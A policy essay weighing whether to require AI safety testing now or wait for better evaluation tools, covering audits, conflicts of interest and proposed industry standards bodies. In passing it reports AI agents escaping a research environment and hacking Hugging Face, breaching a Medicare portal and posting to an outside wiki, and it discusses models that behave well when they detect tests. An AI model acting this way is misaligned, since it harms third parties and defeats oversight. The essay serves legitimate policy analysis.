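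Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, sets a stricter condition. He argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes him and responds that any forecast of future marginal risk is partly speculative. If Casado wants more than a forecast, governments can meet his condition only after the harm has begun.

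The Collingridge dilemma supports acting at least as much as waiting. A technology is easiest to control before it is well understood, so a government that waits for better knowledge accepts that control will be harder. Hayek's point that officials cannot collect knowledge scattered among millions of people also applies less well here than in most of the economy. A handful of companies hold much of the knowledge about frontier models, and a law can require them to share it.

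Later events give some support to both sides. Wiener's bill named cyberattacks on critical infrastructure as a danger in 2024, and Amodei now cites hacking as the risk that has arrived, so legislators had identified the right kind of danger two years early. But in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). A law that required only a test before public release would not have covered a break-in that began inside the company's own research. The information argument is therefore good against a detailed list of precautions, but much weaker against a duty to tell the government what the company has found.

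Amodei has since changed his view, because "now the risks are clearly here". He mainly cites Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that he says showed that frontier AI is a real threat to cybersecurity. He proposes mandatory testing by qualified outsiders in four areas: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks, much as it can ground an unsafe aircraft.

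Amodei's evidence does not support all of this equally. He says that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI acting on its own may not be far behind. By his own account, only the hacking risk had clearly arrived by June. More importantly, seeing a risk more clearly does not improve the test for it. Any assessment of loss of control would need tests for deception and other misaligned behaviour, and nothing in the essay suggests that these weak tests have improved. Under his proposal, officials would use their judgement to weigh an outside assessment instead of applying a pass mark, but that assessment would still rely on poor tests.

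His company also has an interest in the outcome. In August, Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to press reports that Kahn summarises. It could afford testing that a smaller rival might not. Its earlier position suited it too, because Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed that the law require a published safety framework of a kind that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already had. None of this makes Amodei's reasons wrong, but his change of mind shouldn't count for much on its own.

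### A weak method frozen into law

Even legislators who understand the risks could choose a test that soon stops working. Anthropic warned in 2025 that rigid government standards would backfire because evaluation methods go out of date within months. What has happened since to the coding test SWE-bench Verified supports this warning. If a legislature had required the test by law at its launch, companies would still have had to run it 18 months later, when OpenAI itself had stopped trusting it.

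New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers to get an independent bias audit of automated tools that screen job candidates. The auditor must publish an impact ratio, which *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines as the rate at which a tool selects people from one race or gender group, divided by the rate for the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75.

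Many tools give each candidate a score instead of a yes or a no, so the city's consumer protection department proposed new measures of bias for them. *Local Law 144* (2023), an analysis of those measures, argues that they overlook differences across the full range of scores and underestimate bias in a series of theoretical examples. Two groups can look alike on a single summary figure even if one gets far fewer of the top scores that lead to interviews.

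The usual way to avoid lock-in is to have the statute set the duty and let an agency choose the method. This is only a partial solution, because the weak measures in New York came from an agency. Leaving the choice to auditors may also make audits hard to compare. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules left auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

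Voluntary rules avoid lock-in, but they also let a company lower its own standard. In its first safety policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to define a level of safeguards called ASL-4 by the time its models reached the level below, ASL-3. In May 2025, the company treated Claude Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model without having publicly defined ASL-4, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company dropped the promise because it had learned that the promise was a poor one or because keeping it had become inconvenient.

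Anthropic itself gave the best reply to the lock-in argument in the same 2025 proposal. It wanted the law to prevent companies from withdrawing the disclosures they were then making voluntarily. A duty to disclose should be hard to undo, even though testing methods need to change. Lock-in is therefore a strong reason to keep named tests and fixed pass marks out of statutes, but a poor reason to delay requiring companies to test and publish the results.

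### Passing a test that cannot find the danger

Newsom warned of a "false sense of security" because his state's bill left out some models. A test can also create false security about the models it covers. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), a follow-up to *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot establish an upper limit on what a model can do. They conclude that evaluations should not be the main way of ensuring safety. If the law requires a weak test, people may rely on it that way.

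A weak test creates false assurance when officials and customers treat a pass as though it came from a strong test. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 models have a dangerous tendency, and that a test catches 20% of those and never raises a false alarm. Twenty dangerous models fail, and the other 80 pass along with all 900 harmless ones. About 8% of the models that pass are dangerous, compared with 10% of all the models tested, so passing is only weak evidence that a model is harmless. If the test caught 90% of the dangerous models, only about 1% of those that passed would be dangerous.

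Waiting does not avoid this, because companies already reassure the public with voluntary tests. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). An independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to a voluntary standard for evaluators. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies have all the bargaining power. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and to set how extensive they must be.

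Passing a legally required test would probably reassure people more than a company's own report does, though, and it could also shelter the company. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares AI audits to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted.

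The risk of false assurance is the best argument for delaying a rule that models must pass a test before release, and for deception tests it is close to decisive. It is a much weaker argument against a duty to act on a bad result. In the example, every model that failed was dangerous, so a regulator would have been right to order precautions each time. The only mistake was to treat a pass as proof of safety. A law can require a response to failures without giving passes any official status.

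### Doing the minimum to comply

Matt O'Shaughnessy of CDT and his colleagues concluded that organisations tend to do the minimum when they carry out an assessment only because the law requires it. He told Jefferson Public Radio in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that this can make it harder for assessors to win the support they need for deeper changes. His colleague Bogen (2025), in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, adds that vague terms allow "checkbox compliance", which looks rigorous but ignores real risks.

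Legal consequences could also make reports less candid. Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports that cannot block a release. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic considers this an advantage, and *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* also says that it makes the reports more likely to be honest and complete. This is plausible, because an employee who knows that one sentence could stop a product launch will feel pressure to soften it.

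But companies are not especially candid without a legal duty either. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance that warns engineers against mentioning dangers in emails, because an opposing lawyer could use the emails in court. They cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 case that Ford lost after its staff had discussed a risk in writing. So a company with no duty to record dangers has a reason not to. Evaluators have reasons to hold back too. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who wrote two of the state's laws on AI auditors, says evaluators have told her they must be careful if they want companies to let them back in. She thinks strong legal requirements can prevent testing done only for show.

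New York's hiring law is an example of minimum compliance. Employers published only 19 audits linked to the law in its first six months. Much of this failure seems to have come from a loophole that lets employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, which allowed them to skip the audit altogether. CDT also says the law appears too narrow to change what employers do.

The harm from minimum compliance depends on what each company would have done without the law. A company that already gives outside researchers weeks of access and acts on what they find might switch to doing only the less thorough work the law requires, which would reduce safety. A company that does almost nothing would have to do more. O'Shaughnessy's warning is therefore a reason to set a high minimum and leave room for work beyond it. CDT doesn't treat it as a reason to wait. Bogen wants more than testing because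 outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

### Cost, competition and too few assessors

The cost of audits falls hardest on small companies. The US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre told the NTIA, the American telecommunications agency, that an audit costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Another group replied that this was modest compared with the cost of developing the technology. The second group is clearly right about frontier models. A $500,000 audit would cost 0.5% of the $100 million training budget at which SB 1047 would have applied. But the same bill might ruin a start-up with a dozen staff.

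Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, has a broader objection. She wants companies to hire developers and engineers instead of auditors and lawyers, and prefers voluntary frameworks because they adapt faster, according to FedScoop's *NTIA calls for independent audits of AI systems in new accountability report*. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, says that a federal AI agency would leave models in long approval queues and handicap the United States against China. He also accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which a company encourages rules that it can meet easily and its competitors cannot.

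Kahn replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food safety rules. He also points out that China already has stricter laws than the United States on data labelling and on identifying AI-generated content. The China comparison only partly answers Sacks, because labelling content does not delay a model's release. Amodei responds to the charge of regulatory capture by saying that Anthropic favours exemptions for companies with low revenue or low spending on training. In a 2025 proposal, Anthropic suggested cut-offs of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion a year in research or capital spending.

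Exemptions protect small companies, but they are open to Newsom's objection that a dangerous small model could escape the law. Legislators cannot fully address both concerns. It makes sense to require expensive tests of the largest developers first, since they build the most capable models and can best afford the tests. Incident reports are cheap enough that legislators could require them of more companies.

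The shortage of assessors is harder to solve with money. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a non-profit that promotes laws on independent verifiers, told NPR that only a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI models. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard, says that anyone with enough expertise has probably had professional dealings with the companies. CDT's guidelines call for skills ranging from cybersecurity to mental health, so a generalist auditor won't be enough.

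How serious the shortage is depends on how much work the law creates. Six companies signed voluntary safety commitments at a meeting with President Trump in September 2026. If each released four major models a year, and each model needed a separate 20-day evaluation in each of Amodei's four risk areas, they would need 96 evaluations a year. That is 1,920 working days for one team, or a year's work for roughly eight teams. Even a small field could probably supply eight teams, though releases would bunch together and a biology team could not stand in for a hacking team. If the law covered hundreds of companies, the field could not supply enough teams.

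A shortage of trained assessors does not explain all of today's rushed testing. SecureBio was ready to work but had too little time with the model. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, says that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Companies control that timetable, so training more assessors would not change it, but a legal minimum testing period would. The shortage is a good reason to start with few companies and to avoid an approval requirement that could leave every release in a queue, but it doesn't justify letting companies set the timetable.

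### Weak science as a reason for rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues reply to all these arguments by separating substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient, for example, is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They argue that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules help produce the missing understanding.

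The reply depends on Casper and colleagues' claim that the evidence will not arrive by itself. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, and it had little commercial reason to do so. Some harms are also hard to measure in a laboratory, and others have no precedent. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, and Casper and colleagues say those successes helped lull engineers into neglecting safety warnings.

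They list 15 measures that governments could adopt without waiting. Governments could set up research institutes and make developers register frontier models, report their own risk assessments, commission independent ones, report on how people use the models after release, and disclose incidents. In response to the objection that this information might lead to stricter rules later, they argue that it would do so only by persuading policymakers, and that evidence is meant to inform policymakers' decisions.

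One paper that Casper and colleagues criticise is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Bommasani and 16 co-authors. It argues that the risks used to justify "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence. It sets four goals: a classification of risks, research on marginal risk, a classification of possible policies, and a plan that matches policies to circumstances. Casper and colleagues find the goals too vague for anyone to tell when they have been met. They also point out that five of the authors, including a vice-president at Meta, had industry ties that the paper did not disclose. Readers should have known about those ties, but the ties don't refute the paper's argument.

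The positions in the two papers are closer than their tone suggests. Bommasani and colleagues reserve their high standard for highly committal policies, which describes a gate much better than a duty to disclose. They also call for incident reporting and monitoring, but don't give regulators a particular role. A year later, Bommasani was one of two lead writers of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025). According to Singer and colleagues, that report first outlined the "trust but verify" approach, under which companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them while government bodies check their claims. California adopted the approach in its 2025 transparency law, SB 53. Commenting on a draft of the report, CDT (2025) praised its focus on "evidence-seeking policy" and cited Casper and colleagues in support. Daniel Ho, another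 co-author of the 2024 paper, and his colleagues now argue for ongoing evaluation with a basis in law, although they call current evaluation practice thin.

Process rules and substantive rules are harder to separate than Casper and colleagues suggest. A required outside assessment is a process rule, but if it takes 20 days and the company must finish it before release, it also delays the product. They are right that registering a model risks very little, since the worst outcome is some unnecessary paperwork. An independent assessment of a frontier model requires scarce experts and deep access to confidential systems, so it needs a stronger justification, which depends on whether anyone learns anything from it.

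### Does a poor test produce useful evidence?

Whether a poor test is a reason to wait depends on why it is poor. A test might catch only 20% of dangerous models because it covers a small part of what they can do. Ten such tests with different blind spots would together catch about 89% of dangerous models (1 − 0.8¹⁰) if their errors were independent, so requiring many weak tests could produce strong evidence.

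The calculation fails if the tests share a flaw. If a model behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test, ten tests with such signs will all miss the same bad behaviour. So requiring imperfect hacking tests should produce useful evidence, while requiring today's deception tests would produce much less.

Using a poor test can reveal its flaws. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) collected audits carried out under New York's law and identified problems with the required data, the demographic groups covered, the impact ratio and the reliability of the data. They work for Eticas, an auditing firm that built software to help employers comply with the law, so they have an interest in better audit laws but no obvious interest in criticizing this one. Nineteen audits in six months could hardly show how biased the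 city's hiring tools were, but the law gave its critics real audits to examine, and other cities and states can learn from what they found.

Critics can learn in this way only if companies publish more than a score. Because AISI disclosed the router error in its Zero Energy test, readers could work out what the result still meant. A bare report that two models had passed would have misled them. A law meant to produce evidence should require companies to disclose which version the testers examined, how long the testers had, what access they got and what went wrong. SecureBio disclosed that it had four days with Astra, so readers can judge how much weight to give its findings. They might never have learned this under a law that required only the result.

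## Can AI companies be left to develop the tools, with certification later?

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, a plan for letting the industry develop the tests first and making them compulsory later. He wants the United States to set up a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The brokers pay for FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

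### From voluntary review to a compulsory pass

The new body would first decide which models count as frontier models, using benchmarks and thresholds that it would update as AI improves. Models below the thresholds, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

Frontier model developers would then voluntarily share their models up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test for dangerous hacking and biological abilities, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Companies would advise on the first tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so that companies couldn't tune their models to them. It would replace outdated tests, perhaps every quarter at first.

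Testing would become compulsory once the protocol "is shown to be effective and robust". A developer could then release a frontier model in the United States only if the model passed. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis adds that independent experts should hold most of the board seats and that he would like the body to be running "before year-end".

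Under this plan, companies would go from having no legal duty to needing certification before they can release a model. There is no stage in between when they must run the tests and disclose the results but can still release the model. Certification needs better tools than any other duty, so the public could wait a long time for any legal requirement.

### Who decides that the tests work?

Hassabis does not say who would decide whether the protocol works, on what evidence, or by when. The body's board could declare the tests ready, but it could not force a company to take them. Bodies like FINRA, by contrast, can fine firms and exclude them from the market, and most brokers cannot practically do without FINRA membership, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank.

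That power comes from federal law. FINRA can write its own rules, but the SEC must approve them, as the law professor Andrew Tuch points out in Capital's *OpenAI și Anthropic pregătesc un organism pentru controlul riscurilor AI*. According to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026), the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to bodies like FINRA, and the Trump administration has considered putting a similar body for AI under the SEC. Congress or the SEC would therefore probably decide whether to make the tests compulsory.

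Whoever decides will find it hard to rely on a track record. If six companies each release four major models a year, the body will review 24. Even if it clears all of them and none turns out to be dangerous, the same arithmetic as for clean test runs shows that up to 12% of the models the protocol clears in the long run could be dangerous. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 models, or more than 12 years. And if the tests change every quarter, the track record will be for a protocol that is no longer in use.

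Researchers could get an answer much sooner by planting a hidden dangerous skill or habit in some models and counting how many of those models the body catches. This should work fairly well for hacking skill. It would tell us less about deception, because a planted habit may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

Companies may also disagree about the evidence for selfish reasons. A company that expects to fail the tests has a motive to argue that they aren't robust yet, and in the voluntary stage it would be helping to write them.

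Outsiders could not settle such a dispute without seeing the protocol, and secrecy is already a problem. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration set up its own voluntary review of frontier models in August 2026 and kept the rules private. In a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition asked the president to release them. The standard for judging the tests can be public even if individual test questions have to stay secret.

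If nobody declares the tests ready, the voluntary stage continues. Something similar happened with the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), in which companies said they intended to keep their promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Three years later, Congress was still at an impasse, although a bill before it, the FRONTIER Act, would require testing.

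The industry's plans have since moved further from government requirements. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first wanted federal oversight, but by late September they were planning their own body, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. A body without government backing could develop good tests, but it could never carry out the second half of Hassabis's plan.

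It might also have trouble with competition law. Capital reports that the companies would need a statute to protect them from accusations of running a cartel. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has already used the word "cartel" about the big American developers, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

### What the industry can do that governments can't

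AI companies employ most of the people who know how to test frontier models, and they can examine a model throughout its training, long before an outsider sees it. They also own the computers needed for large-scale testing. Hassabis wants industry to provide most of the money, partly because this testing takes so much computing power and partly because of pay. *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* argues that an industry-funded body could offer market wages, which government bodies can't do because of salary limits.

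Speed is another advantage. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that frontier AI moves faster than federal rulemaking. A body that can replace its tests every quarter is much more likely to keep up than an agency that must consult the public on each change.

Government can also handle a model badly when there is no agreed procedure. In June 2026, the US commerce secretary put two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls a few days after their launch. Anthropic had to disable both worldwide overnight and restored access about two weeks later, after negotiations that it said had no rules or protocol. TechCentral notes that under Hassabis's plan, the standards body would have tested Fable 5 against a published protocol before release. It adds that the plan would leave the export-control powers in place, so an administration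 could do the same again.

Companies sometimes hold back by choice. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI cited their recent decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short of safety standards. These pauses are evidence that voluntary restraint can work. But outsiders can't tell how many other models the companies should have paused and didn't, and both leaders mentioned the pauses while asking for tighter rules.

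All this is a good reason to have companies pay for testing, lend staff to it and help design it. Aviation regulators delegate some checks to manufacturers for similar reasons. But deciding when testing becomes compulsory takes no special access to a model, so this is not a reason to leave that decision to companies. People outside the companies also have the skill to build tests. AISI, a government institute, built and ran the Zero Energy hacking test.

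### When the company chooses and pays the assessor

An assessor who depends on a company for work has a reason to judge it leniently. CalMatters reports that Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluation non-profit METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. The evaluators who spoke to the legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan described a similar worry. Neither account gives an example of an evaluator softening a finding, but such pressure would rarely leave a record, and Saurous had little to gain by admitting to it.

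The company has influence over the assessor beyond paying the fee. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant access to confidential information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. A company that dislikes a report can refuse the assessor access to its next model without breaking any agreement.

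Letting a company choose its assessor can do a lot of damage even when every assessor is honest. Suppose that a model has a serious flaw and that each of five assessors has a 70% chance of finding it, independently of the others. If the company hires one at random, the chance that the flaw goes unreported is 30%. If it can see all five reports and publish only the most favourable, the chance rises to 83% (1 − 0.7⁵), because only one assessor needs to miss the flaw. If all five publish, the chance falls to about 0.2% (0.3⁵), because all five would have to miss it. Real assessors share blind spots, so 0.2% is too low, but the assessors are equally skilled in all three cases and the difference comes entirely from who controls publication.

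Bond ratings before 2008 had the same weakness, because the sellers paid the rating agencies. Some financial rules also referred to the ratings, so a high rating was valuable even to a buyer who doubted it. AI audits don't have that kind of legal value yet. If a law later requires an audit before release, a lenient one will be worth far more to a company than it is today. Governments should deal with conflicts of interest before they make certification a legal requirement, and leaving certification until last gives them time to do so.

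AI auditors will be harder to check than rating agencies in one respect. Investors eventually learn whether a bond has defaulted, but a model with a hidden dangerous tendency may cause no visible harm for years. During that time, a lenient auditor can look as good as a strict one.

### Rivalry penalises the careful company

Hassabis himself describes AI companies as locked in an "extremely intense" commercial and geopolitical race. Voluntary review puts a company at a disadvantage in that race. A company that releases a major model every three months and waits 30 days for each review will have its best finished model off the market for about a third of the time, while a rival that skips the review has no such delay. If the law makes every company wait, each loses much less ground to its rivals.

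Large fixed costs make waiting even harder. An opinion article in Common Dreams cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over ten years and cannot cancel about 80% of it, or $414 billion. The article argues that such commitments discourage any pause, even one that the company's own safety researchers recommend. The recent pauses show that this pressure can be resisted, though they came before Anthropic had to answer to public shareholders.

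OpenAI may already have given in to this kind of pressure. The New York Times reported that the company ignored staff who raised concerns about the security of its models months before the models hacked Hugging Face. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the newspaper had seen emails in which executives called for faster testing, and that the testing then went ahead without adequate security checks.

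### What became of earlier promises

In 2023, seven companies made safety promises to President Biden's White House. Some of these involved outside oversight, but O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that the companies did not say who would audit the technology or hold them to account. Google later released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model and its testing, though it had committed to report publicly on its models. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* uses this case to ask how the public could ever verify that a company follows its own standards. The case shows that a company can break a promise without any formal penalty, though one missing document does not show that companies generally break their promises.

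The most important current promise is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that it does not hack other systems
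- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The signatories add that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". As in Hassabis's plan, legal requirements may come later, and nobody has said what would trigger them.

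The outside auditor has the narrow job of assessing whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. If a company designs a monitor to catch only attempts to delete files, an auditor could truthfully report that it works as intended while the model copies passwords.

Avani Desai runs Schellman, the firm that reviewed the coding tool Cursor. Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what counts as independence, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Her firm sells accredited audits and would benefit if accreditation were required, but anyone can check her point against the accord's text.

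The accord also lacks an enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding". TechCentral reports that Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, has noted that international standards bodies such as the Basel banking committee worked because countries and firms that did not comply faced real penalties. Juan Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute is more positive. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, he calls the accord a step forward in many ways, but accepts that it leaves questions open.

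The promises had no dates for the first nine weeks. On 3 December, officials met the signatories and agreed that each company would form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By that date the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

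These dates are progress, because outsiders can now see whether a company misses one. But the companies will hire their auditors a month before they must have standards to audit against. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that there is also no deadline for the auditors to finish. In early December there was no public sign of a completed audit, so there is no evidence yet that the accord has worked, but it is too soon to say that it has failed.

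### Private verifiers with a government licence

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, has proposed a middle way between industry control and a state regulator, which she calls regulatory markets. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum acceptable level of risk. It then licenses private verifiers, and every company the law covers must hire one. The verifiers compete by developing better or cheaper ways to check for that outcome. The government checks the verifiers and revokes the licence of any that do poor work.

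This would keep much of the speed and expertise that Hassabis wants, since a verifier can change its methods without waiting for a legislature. It would also make testing compulsory from the start. But verifiers can compete by being lenient. Competition improves quality only if the government can tell strict verifiers from lax ones, which is difficult for the same reason that testing the models is. Planted faults could help here too. A regulator could send every verifier the same model, with a flaw it has hidden inside, and see which of them find it.

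In the autumn of 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, convened a four-member panel, including Hadfield, that recommended several parts of this design. The panel wanted the state to license auditors and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or technical skill, which would go further than the auditor laws California had just passed. It also suggested that the state consider having officials assign auditors to companies.

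If officials assigned auditors, companies could no longer shop for them, but officials would need to know enough to match the right team to the right model. A simpler option is for companies and governments to pay into a common fund for evaluators. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists proposes this, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Evaluators would then not lose their fee over an unwelcome finding, but they could still lose access if the company chooses whom to let in. Pooled payment therefore needs to be paired with a legal right of access.

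More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have signed a letter that addresses the access problem more directly. They ask companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff and full control over what they publish. In the example of the five assessors, this would move a company from the 83% case towards the 0.2% one. But the letter has no legal force, so a company under pressure can ignore it.

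### A fuller kind of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, describes what a licensed verifier might do. Auditors would use confidential information to verify a company's safety and security claims, and would also judge its practices against outside standards. They would look at the whole company, including models that only its staff use, so their audits would cover cases like the Hugging Face break-in. They would set their own criteria rather than only confirm that the company had met criteria it chose itself. The White House accord doesn't require auditors to do any of this.

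To keep auditors independent, the paper recommends that they disclose their financial ties, that standard contract terms prevent companies from shopping around for auditors, and that people wait before moving between an AI company and an auditor. It calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies. The government would approve this body's standards, and the body could revoke bad auditors' accreditation.

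Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest of their four levels of assurance as a baseline for all frontier AI and the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Companies can adopt these two levels without waiting for the top two to become feasible. Brundage and colleagues propose speeding up adoption partly through buyers and insurers, for example by having governments demand audits of the AI they buy.

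Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate. They would gain from more auditing, but the proposals would also restrict auditors more tightly than anything in force today, so the paper is hard to dismiss as a sales pitch.

### When it is defensible to let industry go first

It makes sense to let companies lead on methods, since they know the methods best and can change them fastest. Letting companies decide when testing becomes compulsory is harder to defend. Leaving certification until later would be reasonable if a law named an outside judge, published the standard the tests had to meet, and set a date for the decision.

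Hassabis told Axios in July 2026 that open-source models, which no government controls, could have dangerous hacking abilities and pose far graver biological and nuclear threats within 18 months. If he is right, a voluntary stage that lasts beyond January 2028 will end too late for some of the dangers it was meant to address.

The law should also say what happens if the date passes and the tests still aren't good enough. Automatically requiring AI systems to pass them before release would be a mistake, because the tests would not have been shown to be reliable. It would be safer to require companies to run the tests and publish the results. Companies could then no longer prolong the voluntary stage by disputing the evidence.

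Even before that date, every frontier developer has to take part in the trial, or the careful ones will fall behind the rest. Evaluators also need secure access and the right to publish while the trial is running. Otherwise, the evidence that the tests work will come from people with a strong interest in saying that they do.

Hacking tests could meet these conditions soon, because a judge can check the results and planted faults are fairly easy to build. Nobody yet knows what a convincing demonstration would look like for deception tests. A promise to make those tests compulsory once they have proved "effective and robust" might never take effect, so a government that accepts that promise should require something else of companies in the meantime.

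## What does delay cost, and how can it be weighed against a poor rule?

While a government waits for better tools, AI companies keep training and releasing stronger models, and even a weak tool would have caught some of the harm those models do. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after going back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI told the government on 10 September. Even a crude search of the same records in June might have found the breach within days.

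Governments also lose evidence while they wait. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted in September that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Outside researchers found about 17,000 posts on a dormant German software wiki and had to rebuild deleted pages from its edit history. Without that history, outsiders might never have learned how large the episode was. Companies can also withhold access to their models. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic kept its latest Claude model out of UK testing before release, after a British government test went wrong in July. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but British testers could not examine the model before customers had it.

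People learn to test frontier models by testing them, and few firms will train staff for work that nobody has to buy. When Australia announced plans for an AI safety regulator, the head of the Australian Computer Society asked who would do the testing: "Where are those people in the plan?", according to the society's publication, Information Age. The question is fair, but if a government waits for trained testers before requiring tests, the shortage will probably continue.

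Bad practices also become harder to change during a delay. Anthropic's system for training models had become so messy by April 2026 that the company froze changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for about a month. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic flagged more than 10% of these environments during the freeze for problems such as broken tasks or rewards for cheating. Companies that build on such systems for another three years will have more to repair when a rule arrives.

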